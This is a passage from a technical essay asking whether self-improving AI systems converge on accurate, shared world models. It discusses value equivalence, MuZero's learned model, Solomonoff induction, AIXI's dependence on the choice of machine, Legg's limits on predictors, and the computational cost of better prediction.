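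The mismatch matters more when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that even when a restricted class contains a model that is value equivalent to the environment, the most likely model in that class may not be. They tested this in simple environments, including a grid of four rooms, by training some models for likelihood and others for value equivalence on the same data. The models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, especially under the tightest restrictions.

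*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the world model was written as computer code. Its predictions were correct to within $10^{-9}$ everywhere the test checked, yet planning with it earned almost none of the available reward because the code lacked a rule that no test case had triggered. This is evidence against judging a model by its average accuracy on a test set, but not against accuracy itself, since the planner needed the missing rule.

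### When a false model teaches faster

In these examples, inaccuracy is at best harmless. Saleh, Martin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Should Models Be Accurate?* that it can help. They argue that nobody can build a perfect model of a complex world, that nobody needs one given value equivalence, and that even a perfect model might not be the most useful. Suppose ten states lead to the same places and have the same value. An agent that practises on the true model has to learn each state's value separately, while a false model that merges the states lets the agent update all ten estimates at once.

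An experiment tested the idea in a small grid where the reward moved every 300 episodes. The agent didn't choose its actions and only estimated how much reward to expect. A system called SynthDyna generated imaginary transitions for the agent to learn from, and was trained only to improve the agent's estimates. In 30 trials, the agent's errors over the last 600 episodes were smaller when it learned from SynthDyna's transitions than when it replayed real ones that held true wherever the reward was.

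The comparison is limited evidence against the value of accuracy. The replayed transitions were accurate, but the researchers left out those that ended an episode, and only those showed where the reward was. SynthDyna therefore beat an accurate model of part of the environment, but it might not beat an accurate model of the whole environment, including the changes in reward.

### What MuZero's model leaves out

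MuZero, a program that DeepMind built to play games, is the best-known case of a model that serves only the goal. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, one network turns recent observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second network takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts the value of a hidden state and which actions a search would favour there. Training adjusts all three together to reduce

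$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\,E_{\text{reward}}(k) + E_{\text{value}}(k) + E_{\text{policy}}(k)\,\right]$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The three terms measure the errors in the reward, value and policy that MuZero predicts for $k$ steps ahead. No term measures how well MuZero predicts the board or the screen, and the hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct them.

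MuZero had no access to the rules of Go, but became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, an earlier program that had them. It also outscored the previous best model-based program, which predicted screen images, in every Atari video game for which Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the two. The Atari result is the strongest practical evidence for the objection, because MuZero ignored most of what the other program tried to predict.

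In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined what MuZero's hidden states contain. They trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, and added a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct the board or screen from the hidden state. The reconstructed boards were mostly accurate for a few steps ahead but blurry by 20 steps. The reconstructed Atari screens were worse, especially for small moving objects. The ball was missing in Breakout, the ghosts were unclear in Ms. Pacman, and the scores tended to blur in all three games.

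Training with the decoder pushed the hidden states to keep more visual detail, but this had no consistent effect on how well MuZero played.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9×9 (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The missing ball is hard to interpret. A player who loses track of the ball in Breakout will lose the game, so a value-equivalent model should keep track of it. The hidden state may still have contained the ball's position. The ball takes up only a few pixels, so the decoder could leave it out with little added error.

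Some of the model's errors did affect play. Guei and colleagues found that MuZero's search averages many value estimates, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. In Go and Gomoku, they cancelled enough for longer searches to improve play. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulated moves.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's model at least predicts reward correctly. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout. They then used each agent's model to predict the total reward from a sequence of actions, up to ten steps ahead in the first two games and five in Breakout. The predictions were very accurate for short sequences, but the errors grew with length, even when the actions came from the policy that had produced the training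 data. The errors were larger still for actions the agent was unlikely to take. MuZero had therefore not learned a fully value-equivalent model, although it is trained to learn one.

In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. MuZero normally concentrates its search on actions it already favours. Without this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout.

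This is the most important finding about MuZero for self-improvement. A system that is going to change its behaviour needs to judge policies it hasn't tried, and a model fitted to its current policy is unreliable for that. MuZero still improves, because it keeps playing and retrains its model on the results. But a system that had to decide on a change before trying it would have a reason to model more than its current policy requires.

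### More goals leave fewer equivalent models

The main reply to the objection is that a system with enough different goals can't ignore much. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of value-equivalent models but never enlarge it. If all other policies and functions can be built from the ones included, only the true model remains, provided it was among the candidates.

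They also give a limit on how much freedom remains. Suppose there are $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, and the rewards are known. Take $m$ policies, none of which is a blend of the others even if the blend may differ from state to state, and $k$ functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. The number of dimensions along which a value-equivalent model can still vary is at most

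$$|\mathcal{S}|\left(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\right)$$

With 20 states and 5 actions, five policies and ten functions leave at most 1,000 dimensions. Adding ten more functions lowers that limit to zero. With only one policy, the limit never falls below 1,600, because a single policy provides too little information about the actions it doesn't take. The recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues likewise requires an agent competent at many goals.

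However, the functions in this result can be anything, whereas an agent with one fixed reward only needs the value functions for that reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) show in *Proper Value Equivalence* that, with this restriction, more than one model usually gives the right value for every possible policy. All such models lead to optimal plans, and they can assign any behaviour to features that never affect value, such as the background of an image. In the four-room grid, one of these models contained many diagonal moves that the real environment doesn't allow, but the errors balanced out, so the value of every policy was still correct.

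A wider range of policies is therefore not enough, and the goals have to vary too. A short calculation shows how many goals would settle the matter when rewards depend only on the state. If $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities under policy $\pi$ and $r$ is the list of rewards, the values are

$$v_\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A model that gives the right values for $|\mathcal{S}|$ independent lists of rewards must have the right matrix, and so the right $P_\pi$. Doing this for each policy of the form "always take action $a$" fixes the whole model. With 20 states and 5 actions, that takes 20 goals and 5 policies.

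Realistic environments have far more states. The eleven lamps alone have 2,048 combinations, so eleven goals, one for each lamp, are far too few to determine the model. Suppose the second and third lamps always switch together. A model that is right about each lamp but treats them as independent will do as well as the true model on bets about any single lamp, but it will use 0.47 more bits per step. Only a goal that depends on both lamps would reveal the error.

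Another version of the reply applies when some states are closer together than others. Suppose an agent could face any goal for which value changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance between states. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model's largest squared error in the average value of the next state is then $C^2 W_1^2$. Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the model's probability must move to match the truth. For a smaller set of goals, $C^2 W_1^2$ is only an upper limit on the error.

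Broad goals therefore do require accuracy, but not necessarily good compression. If a model assigns probability 1 to a thermometer reading of 20.1°C and the thermometer reads 20.0°C, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.1, but the log loss is infinite. So this reply supports the conclusion that a system with many goals will make small errors, but not that its log loss will be low.

### Which systems need a broad model

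An agent that doesn't know its future tasks has the most to gain from a broad model. Suppose the agent with the lamps learns that its next bets will all concern one lamp, and that each of the eleven is equally likely to be the one. If it has modelled only the first lamp, it can expect a reward of 0.54 per step, compared with 0.9 if it has modelled all of them. Modelling each extra lamp adds about 0.04 to the expected reward per step. Whether that gain justifies the extra modelling depends on how much computing power it takes.

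The agent could also wait until it knows which lamp matters. Ten observations would nearly always be enough to show that a lamp tends to stay in the same state. Uncertainty about future tasks therefore justifies learning in advance only what would be slow, expensive or dangerous to learn later. For example, a system that might have to control a reactor should know how reactors fail before it takes control of one.

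Changes in the environment have a similar effect. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that objective mismatch is often tolerable when an agent has a single task, but that developers have to address it when the environment changes. A feature that did not affect reward before the change may affect it afterwards.

Recent work on value-aware models, which learn to predict values accurately rather than observations, shows that what a model must get right depends on the agent's goals. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) discusses a training loss that is zero exactly when the model is value equivalent for the agent's current estimate of value, so the set of acceptable models changes when that estimate changes. *VPFlow* (2026) trains agents to reach various goals and treats two predicted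 states as equivalent for a goal if the agent values them equally for that goal. States that are equivalent for one goal may differ for another, so such an agent has to keep more distinctions as it takes on more goals.

An agent with a single final goal is harder to classify. Turchin's paper-clip maker might need to understand mining, engineering and human psychology, and each task it plans, such as building a mine or conducting a negotiation, works much like a separate goal. Its model could therefore become very broad, but it would still leave out anything that never affects the number of paper clips. A system with another final goal would leave out different things.

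The reply is weakest for a system that an outer process grades on a fixed set of tasks. Such a system needs to predict only what those tasks depend on, and adding tasks doesn't necessarily require it to predict more. In Grimm and colleagues' result, adding a function that is a weighted sum of the existing ones doesn't narrow down the model. Similarly, making a thousand bets on the first lamp, each with a different payout, requires no more knowledge of the panel than making one.

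## Universal induction as the supposed end point

An agent with many goals has to model more of its world than an agent with one, but two agents with many goals could still develop toward different end points. Under Premise 4 they could not, because all improvement in prediction leads toward an ideal that every system shares. The usual candidate is Solomonoff's universal induction, and Yampolskiy's single end point is a practical counterpart to it.

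### Weighing programs by their length

Universal induction gives simpler explanations more weight, so it needs a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer (one that can run any program) print $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them.

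Now suppose someone feeds the computer random bits, tossing a fair coin for each one. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of $L$ bits is $2^{-L}$. Solomonoff, in *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, a lecture from 2003, defines the universal probability of a string by adding up these chances for all the programs that produce it:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|}$$

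Under Solomonoff's prior $M$, the probability that the digit after $x$ is 1 is $M(x1)/(M(x0)+M(x1))$, where $x1$ means $x$ followed by a 1. The shortest program that fits the data, of length $K(x)$, contributes the most, so $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, but every other program that fits also contributes.

Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs matter. One prints 01 forever and is 12 bits long. The other prints 01 five times and then 1s forever, and is 17 bits long. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 32 times the weight, so the next digit is 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97%.

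### How much error the ideal allows

Solomonoff's method comes with a limit on its total error. Suppose a source produces digits according to probabilities $\mu$ that some program can compute, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest such program. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, $K(\mu)$ is small however irregular the tosses are, because the program only has to give the odds. The prior includes this program with a weight of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so for any data $x$

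$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides shows that the total log loss of $M$ is at most $K(\mu)$ bits more than that of the true probabilities, no matter how long the data are. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this into a limit on squared errors. If the true probability of a 1 is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected extra log loss on that digit is at least $2(p-q)^2/\ln 2$ bits. Adding up over all the digits gives

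$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E\left[(p_t-q_t)^2\right] \le \frac{K(\mu)\ln 2}{2}$$

Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications* dates his proof of a bound on the total expected squared error to 1978. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states such a bound in terms of $K(\mu)$, the complexity of the source $\mu$. If the source has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total over an endless sequence is at most about 347. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit about twice as large because it counts each squared error twice, once for the probability of 0 and once for the probability of 1.

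If the total squared error over an endless sequence is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero, but not necessarily quickly. A predictor that was off by 0.1 on every digit, as it would be if it treated the 60% coin as fair, would take about 34,700 digits to reach a limit of 347 on total squared error.

The limit also depends on the computer. On another machine, the program that prints 01 forever might take 15 bits and its rival 11, and the probability that the next digit is 0 would then be only 6%. But any universal computer can run another's programs through a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a constant. If the translator takes 500 bits, a source of 1,000 bits has a complexity of at most 1,500 on the new machine, and the limit rises from 347 to 520. In the example, the two machines' predictions agree after one more digit. If that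 digit is 0, it rules out the rival program, and both machines then predict that the alternation will continue.

### From forecasts to actions

Solomonoff's prior only makes forecasts. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, also acts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it using a universal prior over environments, where an environment is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI follows the policy $\pi$ that maximises

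$$\sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^\pi$$

The sum is over all computable environments $\nu$. The value $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's expected total reward in $\nu$, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI discards environments that don't fit its observations and reweights the rest.

The theorem that Omohundro adapted puts almost no constraints on a rational agent's beliefs. AIXI specifies them using Solomonoff's prior, and it adds planning and a reward to maximise. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed the sum above as a measure of any policy's intelligence. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, so the measure would give an exact meaning to Yampolskiy's "highest possible level of intelligence".

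### Solomonoff's self-improving learner

Solomonoff's own plan for an intelligent machine involved self-improvement. His 1989 paper described a machine that starts with a small set of concepts and works through a carefully designed series of harder and harder problems. In the 2002 version, the machine has some problem-solving techniques and a probability distribution that estimates, from a problem's description, how likely each technique is to be the best. It uses these estimates to divide its time among the techniques. After solving a problem, it revises the distribution and may change, add or delete techniques.

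Solomonoff found that he could express this revision as a type of inference problem the machine already solved, so he proposed giving it to the machine as one of its regular problems. In his abstract for the 2002 NIPS workshop *Universal Learning Algorithms and Optimal Search*, he added that the entire system could in effect replace itself with a more efficient one. *Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) describes a version that runs on desktop computers and learns by reusing earlier solutions and finding pieces of program that occur often.

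The machine in this design works by forecasting which technique will succeed, so prediction is a target of its self-improvement. But the design gives little reason to expect different machines to end up alike. Each solved problem changes the machine's prior, so two copies with different training would come to make different predictions and keep different techniques. Solomonoff regarded this as necessary. He called the idea that one universal distribution can serve for every problem "a half truth", because its errors would shrink very slowly on most problems. He argued that people learn to walk and talk only because they are born with fairly good knowledge of the world they will live in. In his view, a designer gives a machine such knowledge through the choice of machine and its instructions.

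Schmidhuber's program OOPS, built partly under Solomonoff's influence, shows how much a system's history can matter. According to its NIPS abstract, OOPS first learned to produce samples of a simple artificial language. It then used that experience to rewrite its own search procedure, and the new procedure solved a seemingly unrelated problem, Towers of Hanoi puzzles with solutions up to about a billion moves long.

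### Why no program can reach the ideal

Nobody can run Solomonoff's method exactly. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs print the data, but some programs run for a very long time before printing anything, and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever stop, and the same is true of whether it will ever print the data.

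A computer can still approximate the prior by running many programs for a limited time, then more programs for longer. Solomonoff compares this to calculating the square root of 2, which fractions can approach as closely as anyone likes but never equal. The possible error is easy to calculate for the square root of 2, but he notes that no one can ever know a useful limit on how far an approximation is from the true prior. He argues that this rarely matters in practice, because people want to know how accurate their forecasts are, which they can measure on data.

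That is a good defence of approximate induction, but it doesn't help premise 4 much. A self-improving system could measure whether a change improved its forecasts on the data it had, but it could never establish that it had reached the ideal. Solomonoff concluded that scientists with finite computing power can never be certain they have found a final theory.

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a different argument, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a logic of induction. For any computable method of predicting the next binary digit, we can construct a sequence that the method gets wrong at every digit. We run the method and make the first digit the opposite of its prediction. We then choose each later digit the same way, running the method on the digits so far and taking the opposite of what it predicts.

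For example, a simple predictor might always forecast whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 if they are tied. If each digit is the opposite of the forecast, the predictor starts by forecasting 0, so the first digit is 1. It then forecasts 1, so the second digit is 0. Now the digits are tied, so it forecasts 0 and the third digit is 1. The predictor gets every digit wrong, even though the sequence, 101010…, simply alternates.

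Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that every computable predictor fails on some sequence that is not much more complex than the predictor itself, since a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and reversing its answers. Making the predictor choose at random doesn't help, because the program can always output the digit that the predictor is less likely to choose, so the predictor does no better than guessing. Solomonoff's ideal predictor avoids this problem only because it isn't computable, so no program can run it and reverse its answers.

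Every computable predictor fails on some sequence that another computable predictor gets right, so no computable predictor can learn everything the others can. How much this matters depends on where the data come from. A rival with a copy of the predictor could do the opposite of whatever it forecasts, if it could run the copy fast enough, whereas the weather has no such tendency.

### Wider range needs more information

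A more modest goal for a system is to learn every reasonably simple sequence. Legg studies predictors that can learn all sequences of complexity up to $n$, given unlimited data and computing time. He counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it.

Legg's main theorem is that such a predictor must have a complexity of at least about $n$. The proof uses Putnam's construction, which produces a sequence that defeats the predictor and is at most slightly more complex than it. Since the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, this sequence must be more complex than $n$, so the predictor's complexity can't be much below $n$. Legg also shows that little more than $n$ bits suffice. For $n = 1{,}000$, about 1,021 bits plus a fixed amount of code are enough. Nearly all of those bits record how many programs of up to 1,000 bits go on printing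 forever. The predictor runs all programs up to that length in parallel until the recorded number of them have printed enough digits, and doesn't need to wait for the rest.

A predictor can therefore always extend its range, but each extra bit of range takes about one more bit of information. A system that improves only by rewriting itself can gain that information only slowly. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that the complexity of the $n$th version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. Anyone who has the first version and the number $n$ can reproduce the $n$th version by running the process, and writing down a number as large as a million takes only about 20 bits. Together with Legg's theorem, this implies that after a million rewrites, the program's range could exceed the complexity of its first version by only about 20 bits, apart from a constant.

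The limit applies to information, not to skill in general. A program given only the rules of Go can become much stronger by playing against itself, because it uses computing time to work out what the rules already imply. But a system needs outside information to predict an unfamiliar world, and systems in different places will receive different information.

Legg also proved that every consistent formal system able to express claims about what predictors can learn has a complexity limit. For any level above that limit, the system cannot prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even though such predictors exist. If it could, a short program could search for the proof and print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which the main theorem rules out. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal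 system. A Gödel machine that required such a proof before accepting a new predictor would therefore have to reject every candidate meant to learn all sequences up to a level above the limit.

These results have a large exception. Legg proves that one simple predictor, of a fixed size, can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first $n$ digits in fewer than $2^n$ steps, once $n$ is large enough. After seeing $n$ digits, the predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. It then checks the programs in a fixed order and copies the next digit from the first one whose output matches the digits seen so far. The sequences that need a complex predictor take so long to compute that no practical source would produce them. In principle, one short program can eventually learn any sequence a system is likely to meet, but after 50 digits it would need up to $5 \times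 10^{30}$ steps to make its next prediction.

### The choice of machine

The choice of universal computer only adds a constant to the limit on a predictor's error, but Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee holds for AIXI.

Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal prior and any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They then add an environment that behaves exactly as the original prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The new prior, which they call dogmatic, gives this environment a large weight. An agent with this prior never finds out that departing from the policy would not end its rewards, because following the policy produces the same observations either way.

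Suppose the original prior has 1% of the weight of the threatening environment. While the agent obeys, it remains about 99% sure that disobeying would end all future reward. Departing from the policy can therefore be worth at most 0.0099 of the maximum reward, so the agent obeys if it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter calculate that the original machine's programs need at most 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. Those bits raise the limit on total squared error by only about 2.4. The dogmatic machine therefore predicts nearly as well as the original, even though it can fix the behaviour of an agent based on it for the agent's whole life.

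The result holds even in a task that only involves prediction. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each binary digit it announces correctly, and its dogma is a policy that gets only every third digit right. It keeps to the policy and scores a third, worse than the half it would get by guessing. Its internal forecasts can still be excellent, because AIXI provably learns to predict the consequences of its own policy. An agent that cares only about the next reward would not get stuck this way, because a threat about the future doesn't affect it.

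For an agent with a fixed lifespan, Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which every policy is equally good. Their machine scrambles the agent's actions with a string of random digits before passing them to the environment, so what the agent does doesn't affect what it expects.

Leike and Hutter show that, on a suitable universal Turing machine, doing nothing scores almost as high as possible on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. An AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. AIXI was also known to be Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

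The obvious answer is to exclude perverse machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that the ones they constructed are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to do so by measuring how easily machines can simulate one another, but the stable average he hoped for doesn't exist. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike observes that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. It also might not exclude the dogmatic machines, because a policy such as doing nothing takes very few bits to describe.

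### The search for the smallest program

Yampolskiy expects that systems that reach the highest level of intelligence will look for the smallest program with that ability, and so become identical. These results raise problems for each step of his argument.

He concedes that systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit. If intelligence includes the range of sequences that a system can learn, Putnam's argument shows that there is no limit, because any computable predictor can be extended to cover a sequence it fails to predict. If intelligence is the score that Legg and Hutter proposed, there is a limit, but no computable policy reaches it, and systems that used different universal Turing machines to define the score could disagree about which policies come close.

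Even if systems settled on some attainable level of ability, the smallest program with that ability would depend on the language they wrote it in. Two systems using different languages would find different programs, and although neither program would be much longer than a translation of the other, they might work differently. The systems also couldn't generally confirm that they had found the smallest program. A system can show that a shorter program exists by finding one, but to show that none exists, it may have to determine whether some shorter candidate will ever produce an answer. Yampolskiy suggests that a sufficiently capable system might deduce the final design directly from physics and the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. Legg's theorem about proof is a reason to doubt this, at least for very general predictors.

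Legg's simple predictor is also an extreme counterexample to the inference that a system optimizing for speed will end up with short code. The predictor is very short but far too slow to be practical, so such a system would replace it with something longer.

### Limited computing and shared data

Hutter tried to make the ideal computable by placing limits on it. According to his abstract for the 2002 workshop, the resulting version of AIXI, called AIXItl, is superior to any other agent limited to time $t$ and size $l$. Its computing time is of the order of $t \times 2^l$, which is about $10^{30}$ times $t$ for agents of just 100 bits. AIXItl shows that the ideal has a computable version, but it doesn't supply a shared end point, because systems with different limits would have different best agents. AIXItl also shares AIXI's problem of choosing a machine.

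A better defence of premise 4 is that shared data will eventually outweigh any difference in systems' starting points. For prediction, this is largely true. If each of two universal machines can run the other's programs with a 10,000-bit translator, the code lengths their priors give the same data differ by at most about 10,000 bits. For a gigabyte of data, that is about one part in 800,000. This limit holds for any data, even if neither machine can describe its source briefly.

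Universal induction is a less clear end point for systems with little experience. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. An agent that starts with substantial knowledge of Earth will drive better here than a universal agent that has to learn everything, and the universal agent would be unsafe to ride with while it learned. A process that grades systems after limited experience will therefore favour whichever starting assumptions suit its tests, and different tests will favour different assumptions.

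Agents also influence which data they get. AIXI learns to predict what follows from its own actions, but generally not what would have followed from actions it never takes, so two agents with different priors can live in the same world and never correct their disagreements. Leike and Hutter discuss Tor Lattimore's remedy, an agent called BayesExp that explores more than AIXI. Its average performance approaches the best possible whatever machine it uses, but to achieve this it has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. This standard is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap that no policy can escape and then doing as well as the trap allows. An agent that wants to protect what it has would have good reason to explore less and keep some of its original biases.

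Premise 4 therefore holds for systems that receive the same data and keep whatever lowers their log loss on it. These systems improve in the same direction, and with enough data and computing power their forecasts should approach the true probabilities of the source. They need not converge once they act differently, observe different things or have different amounts of computing power. Even systems that make the same forecasts can have different designs.

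## When better prediction costs too much computation

By Good's theorem, evidence that takes no resources to obtain never hurts an agent that can ignore it. But computation always takes time and energy, and usually money. Premise 5 requires that a better forecast be worth more than the resources needed to compute it. If it isn't, a system would have reason to keep a worse predictor, or even to replace a good one with a worse one.

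### The best program for a given machine

In traditional decision theory, a perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that no real agent can do this in an interesting environment, because working out the best action takes time and the world changes meanwhile. An agent that eventually finds the right answer may also be useless, like a chess program that chooses the right move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long.

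They propose judging programs instead of actions. Let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the expected utility of running program $l$ on machine $M$ in a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, with every delay counted. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l}\, V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $l$ ranges over all the programs the machine can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold only finitely many chess programs, and at least one of them would get the best results in tournaments, even if nobody knows which. The definition doesn't mention forecasts. The best program might predict well or might follow a few crude rules, depending on which earns more on that machine.

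Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a mail sorter that jams if it hasn't finished reading the address on one letter before the next arrives. In a numerical example, an agent has three procedures of increasing quality, worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the agent knows it has ten seconds, it should run the 7-second procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in those ten seconds, the most accurate procedure is no longer the best choice. It finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure does so half the time, so its expected value is 0.25. Running all three from fastest to slowest also gives 0.25.

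### Two predictors

Sometimes there is no deadline, but each unit of time an agent takes reduces the value of its result by a fixed amount. Russell and Subramanian prove that the agent should then run the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its running time. The same rule applies to predictors.

Suppose a cheap predictor averages 0.80 bits of log loss per symbol and costs 1 unit of computing per symbol. A costly one averages 0.78 bits and costs 10 units. If each bit saved is worth $v$ units, the costly predictor is better when

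$$(0.80 - 0.78)\,v > 10 - 1$$

which means that $v$ must be more than 450. On a text of a million symbols, the costly predictor saves 20,000 bits and uses 9 million extra units. That could be a good bargain for a space probe with a very slow radio link, and a poor one for somebody archiving files on a cheap disk.

A self-improvement process that tested changes only on log loss would always choose the predictor that uses more computation. If the test also counted computation, the process would choose the predictor that uses less whenever $v$ was below 450. A system that started with the more accurate predictor would then switch to the other one, and this would be a real improvement even though its forecasts would get worse.

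The value of a bit can change, though. For Kelly's gambler, 0.02 bits of extra growth per bet multiplies his wealth by about 1.014. With 100 units, he gains about 1.4 units a bet from the costlier predictor but spends 9 more to run it. With 1,000 units, he gains about 14. He should start with the cheap predictor and switch when his wealth reaches roughly 650 units. Omohundro's rule for dividing resources similarly gave the forecaster more memory once the whole system had more. Both examples suggest that accuracy improves as a system becomes richer, but the gambler's gain grows because his bets grow with his wealth. A system that earns a fixed amount per task might never gain enough from the costlier predictor to cover its extra cost.

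### Adding running time to simplicity

Solomonoff's prior weighs programs by their length and ignores how long they run. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, usually written $Kt$, counts both:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p,x) \,\}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length in bits of a program that prints $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps the program takes. Doubling the running time therefore counts as much as adding one bit to the program.

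Doubling the work can make up for one missing bit of information, because a program can try both values. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives the example of a procedure that searches for a hidden string of $n$ binary digits by testing every possibility. If it can run only $w$ tests, it needs $n - \lfloor \log_2 w \rfloor$ digits as a hint. For a string of 20 digits, about a million tests are enough without a hint, but with a limit of 1,024 tests it needs ten digits. The same string is therefore more complex for that procedure when the work is limited. A cleverer procedure might need fewer tests or a shorter hint.

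Levin's measure leads to a prior that penalises slow explanations. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) give each program a weight of $2^{-|p|}/t(p,x)$. They compare this with Schmidhuber's earlier speed prior, which uses a weight of roughly $2^{-2|p|}/t(p,x)$, so length counts twice as heavily.

Suppose one program of 12 bits fits the data after 1,024 steps, and another of 17 bits fits them after 16 steps.

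| Prior | Weight of the 12-bit program | Weight of the 17-bit program | Favoured program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | $2^{-12}$ | $2^{-17}$ | Short, by 32 to 1 |
| Filan and colleagues | $2^{-22}$ | $2^{-21}$ | Fast, by 2 to 1 |
| Schmidhuber | $2^{-34}$ | $2^{-38}$ | Short, by 16 to 1 |

The two speed priors rank explanations differently. Premise 4 requires one ideal that all systems share, but systems could also end up with different ideals by using different speed priors.

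Penalising slow programs reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Filan and colleagues consider sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. If such a source is deterministic, the number of errors made by a predictor based on their speed-penalising prior grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits. This guarantee is weaker than Solomonoff's, which keeps the total number of errors finite, but it is still strong.

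The priors themselves are slow to compute. Filan and colleagues prove that no program can compute either speed prior in polynomial time in general, and their method for their own prior takes doubly exponential time. A logarithmic penalty is also much milder than the increase in resources a real system needs. A program that runs a million times longer loses only about 20 bits under Levin's measure, but it uses about a million times as much electricity. Speed priors therefore describe what a system should believe if fast explanations are more likely to be true, but not how much computation it should use to work that out.

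### What looks random to a limited observer

Some recent work puts the limit on computing into the definition of information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all the probabilistic models that run within a time limit $T$, and select the one with the shortest total code for the data $X$:

$$P^\star = \operatorname{argmin}_{P}\left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

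The length of that model, $|P^\star|$, is called the data's epiplexity, and it measures how much structure an observer with this time limit can learn. The remaining term, the model's expected log loss, measures what looks random to the same observer.

A pseudorandom generator shows how much the time limit matters. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. If a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million digits, an observer with unlimited time can find the seed and describe the whole string using only that seed and a short program. Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to polynomial time needs a description nearly as long as the string itself and finds almost no structure in it. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

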